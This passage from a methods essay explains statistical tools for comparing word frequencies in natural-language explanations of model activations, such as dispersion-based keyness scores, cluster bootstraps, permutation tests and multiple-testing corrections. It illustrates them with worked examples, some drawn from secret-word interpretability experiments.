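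Egbert and Biber, in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, object that keyword methods treat a corpus as one homogeneous whole, so the resulting keywords are frequent but often come from just a few texts. They instead count the texts that contain a word at least once and compute *G*² from those counts. *KeyWords*, in the WordSmith Tools manual, describes this as an option and illustrates it with 24 academic texts on medicine.

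The four explanations of one activation are more like drafts of the same text than separate texts, so the activation is the better unit for dispersion. Suppose the eight reference mentions of "ship" come from four of the 200 reference activations, or 2%. If the target mentions come from six of the 50 target activations (12%), *G*² for activations is 8.1. If they come from 24 (48%), it is 66.9. The score based on explanations is 46.9 in both cases.

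Sönning calls the share of texts with at least one mention text dispersion. Finer measures also consider how evenly the mentions are spread. Gries (2021) responded to Egbert and Biber with a method that uses frequency as well as dispersion. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, extends it to three quantities: how often a word occurs in the target set, how strongly it is associated with that set, and how much more evenly it is spread there than in the reference set. The last two rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions departs from another. For dispersion, let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the share of the word's mentions that fall in part *i*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* that part's share of the whole set. The divergence is

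*D* = Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*v<sub>i</sub>*/*s<sub>i</sub>*)

*D* is 0 when the mentions are spread in proportion to the size of the parts. For "ship", it is log<sub>2</sub>(50/6) = 3.1 if the mentions come from six activations and log<sub>2</sub>(50/24) = 1.1 if they come from 24. Gries converts *D* to an evenness score, 1 − *D*/(1 + *D*), which is 0.25 and 0.49 in these two cases, and then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

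The argument for keeping three quantities is that each can mislead on its own. Gries compared the academic texts in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, with the rest of the corpus. Thousands of words had a perfect association score because they never occurred outside the academic texts, including "brucellosis" and "glycerolized", which are too rare to characterize academic writing. The top 50 words by *G*² included "staining" and "bronchial", which occurred 37 and 29 times but in only one file each. Sorting by dispersion gave words such as "results", "method" and "however".

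Gries prefers to examine the three values separately, but also offers ways to combine them, such as adding dispersion to the product of association and frequency. The combined list was judged better by reading the lists with general academic vocabulary in mind, so someone looking for the subject of a particular set of texts might prefer "bronchial". Frequency and dispersion are also hard to separate for rare words. Six mentions of "harbour" can reach at most six activations, so its evenness cannot exceed 0.25, which is also the evenness of the 24 mentions of "ship" in the concentrated case.

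Dispersion matters even more for explanations, because the most evenly spread words often come from the explainer's stock phrases. A word's dispersion therefore has to be compared with its dispersion in the reference set. "Structured" might occur for almost every activation in both sets, and only comparing the share of activations in each set would show that it is not distinctive.

The right unit of analysis also depends on the claim. In the rigged-tool case, "deception" appeared only where the model gave its answer. The word would look like chance if counted across all positions in the transcript, but it could look highly consistent across many transcripts of the same kind, with one position sampled from each.

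### Studies that compare the scores

In the largest of these comparisons, Sönning tested 32 measures on how well they find verbs typical of academic writing when research articles are compared with fiction. Sönning divided a large corpus of American English into 100 subsets of about 520 texts, half academic and half fiction, and used each measure to rank 700 verbs in every subset. Sönning then checked the rankings against an established list of academic vocabulary, which contained 223 of these verbs. Coverage is the share of those 223 verbs ranked in the top 223, and reliability is how similar the rankings were across subsets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

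| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in text dispersion | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| *G*² | 0.48 | 0.81 |

A random order has an expected coverage of 0.32 (223/700), so *G*² did better than chance but far worse than the best measures. The weakest measure in *G*²'s group, a signed form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reached 0.30, no better than chance.

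The Wilcoxon test compares the word's rate in each target text with its rate in each reference text and considers only which is higher. The corresponding descriptive measure is the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen target text has a higher rate than a randomly chosen reference text, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For explanations, the rate can be the share of an activation's four explanations that contain the word. If the reference mentions of "ship" come from four activations, two from each, the probability of superiority is 0.55 in the concentrated case and 0.73 in the spread-out one.

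Sönning was surprised that simple differences did better than ratios, for both frequency and dispersion. One likely reason is that a word must be common in the target set to have a large difference, but not to have a large ratio. The academic list favors frequent, widely used words, so the test may have given differences an unfair advantage. The texts were about 5,000 words long, whereas an NLA explanation is usually a few hundred words at most. Sönning recommends repeating the test with much shorter texts. The 32 measures did not include LRC or the log-odds score with an informative prior, the two scores designed to combine size and certainty.

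Evert, Dykes and Peters tested LRC in a 2018 study of 1,200 German press articles on drug-resistant bacteria, containing 1.3 million words and punctuation marks. They used two national newspapers as references. Dykes and Peters (2020) describe that study's design in *Reconstructing argumentation patterns in German newspaper articles on multidrug-resistant pathogens* and use the same approach to study arguments. They took the top 200 words by *G*², log ratio and LRC and assigned them to argumentation patterns that one of them had previously found by reading 343 articles. They independently judged which words were relevant and agreed 82% of the time, compared with about 59% expected by chance.

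Using the keywords, Dykes and Peters found most of the known patterns and two new ones. *G*² selected broader words and the log ratio more specific ones, from noticeably different frequency ranges, so the researchers used both measures. Evert reports that LRC's top 250 words overlapped well with those of the established measures, which supports its role as a compromise. But overlap doesn't show that the words are better, and no one has yet compared LRC with the log-odds score on a task with known answers. Evert also notes that the 2018 study and Egbert and Biber independently found that counting documents is more robust than counting word occurrences.

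Before their test of reference corpora, Pojanapunya and Watson Todd compared *G*² with the odds ratio. They used each score to compare scam emails with general British English, and applied linguistics articles with articles from other fields. Both scores found words related to the subject matter, but *G*² favored words common in general use, while the odds ratio favored specialized words. They concluded that *G*² helps describe a genre and the odds ratio suits a critical reading of particular issues.

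### A default score

For most keyword summaries, LRC computed from the number of activations with a mention is a sensible default. It avoids giving high ranks to trivial differences, as *G*² can in large sets, or to rare words, which top a list sorted by log ratio. Counting activations also makes the score depend on dispersion, or how widely a word's mentions are spread. With four words tested and the eight reference mentions again in four activations, "ship" scores 2.7 if its target mentions come from 24 activations, but 0, just short of significance, if they come from six. When several activations come from the same conversation, the conversation is usually the better unit to count.

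The list should also give each word's mention rates and its share of activations in both sets. Readers can then see that "ship" went from 1% to 12% of explanations, and can compute any of the other scores later.

LRC is too insensitive for words that appear in more than about half of the units. The difference in mention rate or the odds ratio works better for these words, with a confidence interval that allows for the dependence between explanations. This applies particularly to genre and format labels, and to any-of-*K* counts with a large *K*.

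The log-odds score with a prior is preferable when the target set is small and a broad collection of explanations by the same explainer is available to estimate the usual word rates. Monroe and colleagues note that their model also extends to several characteristics at once. A researcher could therefore separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of prompt, which isn't possible with a single two-by-two table.

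A score based on dispersion can hide a signal confined to a few activations, such as a secret that surfaces at one point in a conversation. To find such a signal, it makes sense to sort by the log ratio for explanations and read the explanations behind each word, although the list will be longer and contain more false leads. *G*² is still useful for quickly checking whether two small sets differ at all, but its order is not a ranking of importance.

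## Estimating sampling error

Anyone who repeats a study of explanations will get somewhat different counts, and therefore different scores. How different depends on which parts of the study they redo. Generating new explanations of the same activations usually changes the counts less than sampling new conversations does, and training a new explainer may change much of the vocabulary.

### Five levels of variation

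A margin of error accounts for sampling variation only at the levels where the researcher took more than one sample, so what the researcher needs to sample and count depends on the claim being made.

| Claim | What has to vary | Unit to count |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer tends to use this word for this activation | Repeated samples of the activation | Explanation |
| The word recurs throughout this conversation | Token positions | Position, or a block of neighboring positions |
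| The word is typical of conversations of this kind | Prompts | Conversation |
| This kind of fine-tuning brings out the word | Explained models | Fine-tuned model |
| The word doesn't depend on one particular explainer | Training runs of the explainer | Training run |

With a thousand explanations of a single activation, we can estimate the explainer's mention rate for that activation to within about three percentage points. The explainer samples each explanation independently, so the usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is correct for this estimate. But they don't show how the rate varies between conversations.

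Few studies sample the levels at the bottom of the table. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders but counted words in feature descriptions from only one, so their margins for "substring" and "phrase" do not include variation between training runs. NLA studies usually have one released NLA for each model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues were surprised that the secret word appeared more often at the best token position for Qwen2.5-7B than for the larger Gemma-3-12B, and more often for Gemma-3-27B than for Llama-3.3-70B. With one NLA per model, no one can tell whether the models themselves differ or some of the NLAs just turned out better.

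Prompts raise a different difficulty, because researchers usually write or choose them instead of drawing them at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model evaluations, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The same assumption lets researchers compute a margin of error for prompts, but the margin applies only to prompts of the same sort. The 20 neutral prompts in the secret-word experiments ask for things like a poem about rain in a desert town, a dinosaur birthday party and a riddle about a shadow, so no formula can extend the results to legal questions or long coding sessions.

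### Burstiness

Most standard tests for word counts assume that each occurrence is independent of the others, but in real texts, occurrences of a word often cluster in the same documents. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared words that each occurred about 1,000 times in 85,432 news stories from 1989. If *f* occurrences fell at random among *D* stories, about *D*(1 − e<sup>−*f*/*D*</sup>) stories would contain the word. For "somewhat", this formula predicts 1,007 stories, and the actual number was 979. For "boycott", it predicts 1,003, but the word appeared in only 676, because a story that mentions a boycott tends to be about one and to use the word again.

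This tendency of a content word to recur once it has occurred is called burstiness. *Distribution of content words and phrases in text and language modelling* (Katz, 1996) is a standard reference on it, and proposes a model in which some documents have no chance of containing the word and the rest use it at varying rates. Church and Gale found that this model fitted the distribution of "boycott" much better than random scattering did. *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) gives a rule of thumb for such words. If a share *p* of documents contain the word, the share that contain it at least twice is nearer to *p*/2 than to *p*². If 1% of news stories mention Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler, about one story in 200 mentions him twice, whereas independence would imply one in 10,000.

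Church and Gale note in *Poisson mixtures* (1995) that word rates vary with genre, author and topic, and even from paragraph to paragraph. Anything that raises a word's rate only in some places makes its occurrences cluster, and the activation being explained has this effect on the words in explanations. Counting a word at most once per explanation removes the repetition within a text, such as the twelve mentions of "rabbit" in the couplet explanation. But the four explanations of that activation still describe the same internal state, and the activations at neighboring positions come from the same conversation.

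Like "somewhat", a stock phrase such as "Final token" appears at much the same rate whatever the activation. A word that reflects the content of a particular activation is more like "boycott", because its rate varies from one activation to another. Tests that assume independence are therefore likely to be least accurate for the words that readers care about.

### How badly the standard tests fail

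Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two collections of 410, so there was no systematic difference between them. For each word, Kilgarriff computed the chi-squared term (|*O* − *E*| − 0.5)²/*E*, where *O* is the observed count and *E* the expected one. This term would average 0.5 if individual words were distributed at random, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group. The difference between the two collections was statistically significant for very many words, including most of the common ones.

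Kilgarriff concludes that people choose words for a purpose, so the hypothesis of random choice is always false and enough data will always refute it. This conclusion combines two problems. The first is that words cluster within texts, which the experiment shows because it assigned texts at random. The second is that *G*² and similar scores are sensitive to trivial differences in very large samples. A better test can solve only the first problem.

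Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, measured how much a better test helps. They randomly split 400 works of fiction in half 500 times and applied six tests to each of 3,302 words. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance is involved. Because the halves are random, the *p*-values for a word should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05.

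| Test | What it treats as independent | Words whose *p*-values were not evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio (*G*²) | Each word | 65% |
| Chi-squared | Each word | 57.6% |
| Inter-arrival time | Each gap between occurrences | 16.3% |
| *t*-test, Wilcoxon, bootstrap | Each text | 3.6% to 4.8% |

These percentages are the share of words for which a test was unreliable, not the share of findings that were false. As a check, Lijffijt and colleagues assigned individual words at random, which breaks up the texts. *G*² then gave *p*-values that were too small for only 3.9% of the words, and chi-squared for none. The clustering of words within texts therefore explains the failures.

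For example, the name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women, and both *G*² and chi-squared gave a *p*-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences in the men's fiction came from one book, and the name appeared in only five of the 409 texts with an author of known gender. The tests that treat each text as a unit gave *p*-values between 0.19 and 0.78. Less obvious cases are more dangerous. According to chi-squared, men also used "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often, which a reader could easily take as a discovery about men's interest in space. None of these differences was significant in the bootstrap test once the researchers allowed for the number of words tested.

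Even the better tests had trouble with rare words. For words with 20 to 50 occurrences, the *t*-test and the Wilcoxon test failed in nearly half the cases, and the bootstrap did best. Many candidate keywords are at least that rare.

Linguists still disagree about whether to test for significance at all. Gries replied to Kilgarriff in 2005 that effect sizes and confidence intervals can deal with the problem of large samples. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, challenged the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a language from a collection of texts. This objection is weaker for repeated samples of an activation, which are random draws, than for hand-picked prompts. For a keyword summary, a confidence interval for the difference in mention rates is the most useful result because it gives both the size of the difference and the uncertainty,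 but it must allow for clustering.

### The design effect

We can calculate how much clustering increases the sampling error. Suppose there are *N* activations with *m* explanations each, and let *x<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if explanation *k* of activation *i* contains the word and 0 otherwise. Each *x<sub>ik</sub>* has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the word's mention rate. Values for two explanations of the same activation have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation, and values for different activations are uncorrelated.

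The number of mentions for one activation is a sum of *m* terms. Its variance is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>*) = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Adding up the *N* independent activations and dividing by (*Nm*)² gives the variance of the mention rate:

Var(mention rate) = (σ²/*Nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

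The factor σ²/*Nm* is the variance for *Nm* independent explanations. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is 1 if explanations of the same activation are no more alike than explanations of different activations, and *m* if they always agree.

With four explanations per activation and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. A set of 200 explanations carries as much information as about 71 independent ones (200/2.8), and the standard error is 1.67 times the value given by the ordinary formula.

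The design effect for a word can be estimated from the share of each activation's explanations that mention it. The standard deviation of these shares divided by √*N* is the clustered standard error, and the design effect is the square of its ratio to the ordinary standard error. If the 24 mentions of "ship" in the invented table come from 14 of the 50 target activations, seven with one mention each, four with two and three with three, the clustered standard error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 from the ordinary formula. This gives a design effect of 1.9, or a ρ of about 0.29.

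Miller recommends the same correction for evaluations whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error on DROP was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 9, so the questions carried as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Miller suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions. A keyword summary could likewise give the mention rate for "ship" as 12% (standard error 3.1 points, 200 explanations, 50 activations).

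A weak correlation also matters when the groups are large. If a study includes explanations of 100 positions in each of 50 conversations, and ρ within a conversation is only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 5,000 explanations carry as much information as about 460 independent ones. Researchers should then compute the shares for each conversation instead of each activation.

Each word has its own ρ, so a single stricter cutoff for the whole list does not solve the problem. As Lijffijt and colleagues point out, accounting for clustering changes how the words rank. A cutoff strict enough for "boycott" would needlessly discard evenly spread words like "somewhat".

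### More activations or more samples

Sampling *m* explanations per activation instead of one multiplies the variance of the estimate by [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*, where ρ is the correlation between explanations of the same activation. With ρ = 0.6 and *m* = 4, this factor is 2.8/4 = 0.7, a 30% reduction. Explaining four times as many activations once each requires the same number of explanations and reduces the variance by 75%.

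| Design, with ρ = 0.6 | Explanations | Variance relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50 activations, 1 explanation each | 50 | 100% |
| 50 activations, 4 explanations each | 200 | 70% |
| 50 activations, 100 explanations each | 5,000 | 60.4% |
| 200 activations, 1 explanation each | 200 | 25% |

The variance can never fall below ρ times its original value, however many explanations the researcher samples for each activation. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so ρ = 1/3. Answering every question four times halves the variance and answering it six times cuts it by 56%, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

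If obtaining a new activation costs *c* times as much as generating one explanation, the most efficient number of explanations per activation is

*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, taking four explanations per activation is best only if *c* is 24. It is usually much smaller, because the model processes the prompt only once, whereas the explainer generates a hundred or more tokens one after another. For most claims about a set of conversations, it is therefore better to take one explanation per activation and use as many different conversations as possible. A second explanation for some of the activations is still worthwhile, because it is the only way to estimate ρ between samples. Taking more explanations per activation makes sense when the claim concerns one particular activation, or when there are few activations to study.

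Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. In an example with true-or-false questions, always taking the most likely answer removes the variance between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every probability becomes 0 or 1. It can also shift the average, because less likely answers are never chosen.

Reading the explainer's probabilities directly avoids the error from sampling explanations, but only for the opening word. To measure how often explanations begin with "Structured", a researcher can average the probability that the explainer gives to that opening. Later words depend on the tokens before them, so measuring their frequency still requires sampled explanations.

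### "Ship" and "harbour" by activation

The simplest way to allow for clustering is to count the activations with at least one explanation that contains the word. If the six mentions of "harbour" come from two of the 50 target activations, and the eight reference mentions of "ship" come from six of the 200 reference activations, the counts are two and six.

| | "ship" | "harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Target explanations with the word | 24 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
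| Reference explanations with the word | 8 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| Target activations with the word | 14 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Reference activations with the word | 6 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| *G*² from explanations | 46.9 | 19.5 |
| *G*² from activations | 26.2 | 6.5 |
| Exact one-sided *p* from activations | 0.0000005 | 0.039 |

If the two activations for "harbour" had fallen at random among the 250, the exact chance of both landing in the target set would be (50/250) × (49/249) = 0.039. The probabilities computed from explanations were all below 0.0001, which made the evidence look overwhelming. But a coincidence with probability 0.039 is expected about once in 25 tries, and a summary considers far more than 25 words. The evidence for "ship" remains strong.

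*G*² is inaccurate with so few activations, so an exact test is safer. A value of 6.5 corresponds to a two-sided probability of about 0.01, which should be larger than the one-sided probability of 0.039 but is smaller.

Reducing an activation to yes or no ignores how many of its explanations mention the word. The bootstrap and the permutation test described below use this count. They also work for scores whose standard error has no convenient formula.

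### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of explanations instead of single ones, as Lijffijt and colleagues did with whole texts.

1. Draw 50 activations at random from the 50 in the target set, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all. Keep the four explanations of each activation together.
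2. Draw 200 activations from the reference set in the same way.
3. Compute the difference in mention rates, or any other score, from the explanations drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% confidence interval.

If several activations come from the same conversation and the claim is about conversations, the researcher should draw whole conversations, with all their activations. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average because the clustered standard error gives nearly the same answer. If "ship" appears twice for two of its six reference activations and once for the other four, the standard error of the difference in mention rates is 3.2 points. The 95% interval is then 4.8 to 17.2 points, compared with 6.4 to 15.6 under the ordinary formula.

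About 13% (0.96<sup>50</sup>) of the draws from the target set will miss both activations that mention "harbour". The difference is 0 in those draws, so the interval includes 0.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. With only five transcripts, as in the test of unexpected foreign-language answers, resampling can produce only 126 different combinations. The resulting interval will usually be too narrow, and no formula can make up for having so few transcripts.

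### A permutation test that shuffles activations

A permutation test asks how large the difference would be if the labels "target" and "reference" meant nothing. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, describes a version that shuffles whole documents. With activations in place of documents, it works like this:

1. Compute the score for every word with the real labels.
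2. Put all 250 activations together, each with its four explanations, and randomly relabel 50 of them as the target set and the other 200 as the reference set.
3. Compute the score for every word again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.
5. For each word, count the repetitions *r* in which the score was at least as high as the real one. The one-sided *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real labeling among the possible ones, so *p* is never zero. With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1). If having 1,000 candidate words lowers the cutoff to 0.00005, the test needs at least 19,999 shuffles for any word to pass, and more for an accurate value. Mildenberger suggests a few thousand shuffles to eliminate most words and a much longer run for the rest. Each shuffle is used for all the words, which saves time and preserves the tendency of certain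 words to occur together.

If the score is the difference in mention rates, "harbour" matches its observed value only when both of its activations are in the target set. The test therefore gives about 0.039 again, but without a special formula.

Mildenberger tried the permutation test on 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament, comparing 1991–2000 with 2001–2010. The usual *G*² test found about 40% of the 193,170 different words significant at the 5% level. Mildenberger then shuffled the transcripts between the two periods 100 times, so that no real differences remained. In most shuffles, the *G*² test still found many more significant words than the expected 5%, while the permutation test usually did not.

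The shuffle is valid only if the activations would be interchangeable without a real difference, so it requires a well-matched reference set. When both sets contain several types of text, Mildenberger suggests shuffling within each type.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original on the same prompts calls for a different shuffle, because the two activations from one prompt form a pair. The researcher should swap the two labels within each pair at random, in effect tossing a coin for every prompt. The standard error should likewise come from the difference within each pair. Miller gives the formula

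SE<sub>paired</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* · SE<sub>A</sub> · SE<sub>B</sub>)

where SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> are the standard errors for the two models and *r* is the correlation of their results across prompts. If the standard errors are equal and *r* is 0.5, pairing halves the variance at no extra cost. The gain comes from prompts that make a word more likely in both models.

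### Words that never appear in the reference set

The bootstrap cannot estimate the background frequency of "harbour", because the word is absent from the sample of 200 activations and therefore from every resample. The interval would run from 0 to 0, even though the word's true frequency may be above 0.

If a word appears for a share *p* of activations, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one for which this chance is 5%:

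(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 activations, the upper bound is 1.5%. Using the 800 explanations as *n* would give 0.4%, which is too low unless explanations of the same activation are independent.

If the explainer mentions a harbour for 1.5% of ordinary activations, the rate at this bound, then at least two of 50 target explanations will contain "harbour" about 17% of the time. A larger reference set could resolve this uncertainty, and it is easy to collect because it can consist of ordinary text. With 2,000 reference activations and still no mention, the bound would fall to 0.15%, and the chance of two or more mentions in 50 explanations would fall to about 0.3%.

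For very small samples, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*. If a word never appears in five transcripts, its true share could still be as high as 45%.

### When different prompts give the same activation

The formulas count activations, so they give wrong estimates if some activations are copies. In the secret-word experiments, all 20 prompts followed the same fixed text and so shared its activations. With four explanations per prompt, Blasi Núñez and colleagues had 80 explanations of a single activation difference at each position in that text.

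This explains why hit rates before the user's prompt were nearly all-or-nothing. For each fine-tuned model, the hit rate there estimates the chance that at least one of four explanations of a single vector contains the secret word. If each explanation has a 60% chance of containing it, the chance for four is 97%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance for four is 4%. Inside the user's prompt, where the activations differ, hit rates were mostly below 30%, but far fewer fine-tuned models had a rate of exactly zero.

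The 20 activations are identical, and any other prompt after the same fixed text would give the same activation, so the choice of prompts adds no sampling error. The fine-tuned models can still differ. Suppose that explanations at such a position always name the secret word for ten of the 20 fine-tuned models and never for the other ten. The average hit rate is 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Treating the 400 combinations of model and prompt as independent would understate the standard error as 2.5 points.

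Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLAs further and tracked the results on seven fine-tuned models held out of the training. They averaged over two training runs, which gave 14 combinations of model and run. At positions before the user's prompt, a single model switching from failure to success in one run raised the average by about 7 points, and the curves jumped up and down between checkpoints. At positions in and after the prompt, the curves changed smoothly. The checkpoint with the highest peak before the prompt could easily have ranked first by chance.

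Researchers can easily find identical activations by comparing their values before sampling any explanations. They can then count each distinct activation once and get more variety by changing the system prompt or adding more fine-tuned models. Using other positions in the fixed text also helps. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend inspecting several positions together, because a secret word missing at one usually appears at another. But positions from the same text and model count as one group in any claim about fine-tuned models.

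Duplicates matter for training as well as for measurement. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took the secret-word training data for Gemma-3-12B from one position in the fixed text, so the 140 prompts for each of six fine-tuned models gave only six distinct activation differences in total. On the seven fine-tuned models kept for the final test, further training raised the mention rate of the secret word from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma and from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data came from positions inside the prompt. The lack of variety in Gemma's data may partly explain its smaller gain, though the two NLAs also differ in other ways.

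## Choosing which words to report

Whether a *p*-value of 0.039, like the one for "harbour", counts as evidence depends on how many words the researcher tested.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

Suppose a researcher tests 2,000 words at the 5% level and there is no real difference between the sets. About 100 words will pass by chance (2,000 × 0.05), and the 20 highest-scoring words will make a convincing list.

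The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate, α, by the number of words tested, *m*, and a word passes only if its *p*-value is at most α/*m*. The chance of reporting even one false word is then no more than *m* × α/*m* = α. For 2,000 words and α = 5%, the cutoff is 0.000025. "Ship", whose activation counts gave a *p*-value of 0.0000005, passes easily. "Harbour" fails because its *p*-value is about 1,600 times the cutoff.

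Many rare words cannot pass. With 50 target and 200 reference activations, a word that appears for six activations has a *p*-value of at least 0.00005, even if all six are in the target set. The researcher can drop such words before counting the tests, as long as the decision depends only on a word's total across both sets. If this leaves 400 words, the cutoff rises to 0.000125.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It allows some false words on the list but limits their expected share to a chosen rate *q*, called the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

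*p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ *kq*/*m*

and reports the first *k* words. With 2,000 words and *q* = 10%, a list of 40 words requires the 40th *p*-value to be at most 0.002. "Harbour" could pass only if nearly 800 words had *p*-values at least as small.

Words often occur together, as "couplet", "rhyme" and "verse" do. Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any correlation, but the cutoff becomes stricter than necessary because ten words that always appear together count as ten tests instead of one. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive correlation. Even then, false words can appear in groups. If the target set happens to contain more conversations about poetry, the whole vocabulary of poetry may pass at once, so one list may have no false words and the next may have dozens. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any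 correlation, but for 2,000 words it makes every cutoff about eight times smaller.

Resampling can do better than corrections that ignore the correlations in the data. In each shuffle of the permutation test, the researcher records only the highest standardized score of any word. The cutoff for the whole list is the score that this maximum exceeds in 5% of shuffles. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) develops a related method for testing around 10,000 concepts on a few hundred texts. A researcher who can tolerate a few errors can limit the chance of *k* or more false findings instead of the chance of even one. Carlson's framework can also limit the chance that the share of false findings in a list exceeds a set level, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg controls only the average share.

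### Why the top words look too strong

Even when the words at the top of a list are real findings, their measured effects tend to be too large. Each measured difference is the true difference plus an error, and sorting by the measured difference favors words whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose the true differences vary around zero with variance τ², the errors have variance σ², and both follow normal distributions. The expected true difference for a word with a measured difference *d* is then

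*d* × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If τ is 3 percentage points and σ is 2, a word with a measured difference of 12 points has an expected true difference of 8.3 points.

A strict cutoff makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose a word has a true difference of 5 points with a standard error of 2. To pass the cutoff for 2,000 words, its measured difference must be at least about 8.1 points, which happens about 6% of the time. So whenever this word makes the list, its reported effect is at least 60% too high. Generating new explanations of the same activations only partly corrects this, because the choice of activations also contributes to the error.

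### A discovery half and a confirmation half

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing the words on one half of the data and estimating their effects on the other. The errors in the second half had no influence on the choice of words, so they average out to zero. Researchers should randomly assign whole activations to each half, or whole conversations if the claim concerns conversations, because the halves are not independent if explanations of the same activation end up in both. They should split the reference set as well.

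The split also reduces the number of tests. If the discovery half yields 20 words, the Bonferroni cutoff in the confirmation half is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Suppose the mentions of "ship" divide evenly, so that in the confirmation half the word appears for 7 of 25 target activations and 3 of 100 reference activations. The exact *p*-value is about 0.0005, and "ship" passes. "Harbour" cannot be confirmed. If both its activations land in the confirmation half, the word never appears in the discovery half and can't be selected. Otherwise the confirmation half has at most one of them, and the *p*-value is at least 0.2.

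Splitting the data gives a weaker test for "ship". The word's *p*-value was 50 times smaller than the cutoff on the full data, but it is only about five times smaller after the split. However, the split gives the researcher an unbiased estimate and allows any search of the discovery half, including one that tries several scores, counting rules and groupings of words. A Bonferroni correction for 2,000 words does not cover that kind of search.

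Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue for such splits in social science. A researcher who studies how a treatment affects what people write needs a rule that turns each text into a category or score, and usually develops it by reading the texts. Egami and colleagues see two problems with using the same texts to estimate the effect. One is overfitting, which can happen to well-meaning analysts because text allows so many possible rules and people easily find reasons for a chance pattern. Close reading may therefore not catch the mistake.

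The other problem is that the categories depend on who received the treatment. In the paper's example, two people would write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not, and two others would write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. If only the first two are treated, the researcher sees only morals and immigration and defines categories for those. A different random assignment would have produced different categories, so it is unclear what quantity the study estimates. A keyword list has the same weakness, because a new sample of activations would have produced different words.

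Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data equally by default and using the test half only once, for estimation. Even preprocessing decisions must be based on the training half. Following this rule can require collecting new data, as it did in their own experiment. They asked 1,000 people how the government should treat a man who had entered the United States illegally, and sorted the answers into topics. After applying the topics to the test half, they realized that some of their labels were inaccurate. Relabeling at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a new experiment with another 1,000 people.

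The discovery part can be smaller when there is plenty of data. The same researchers used 10% of a collection of 113,424 consumer complaints for discovery and 90% for estimation. If data is limited, researchers can swap the halves and average the two estimates, as *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) does for causal effects. For keywords, swapping produces two lists that may differ, and the words that pass in both directions have the strongest support.

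### Words named in advance

A researcher who names a single word before seeing any explanations doesn't need to correct for searching through many. If "harbour" were that word, its *p*-value of 0.039 would be significant at the 5% level. The same counts are weak evidence if the researcher found the word by searching 2,000 candidates.

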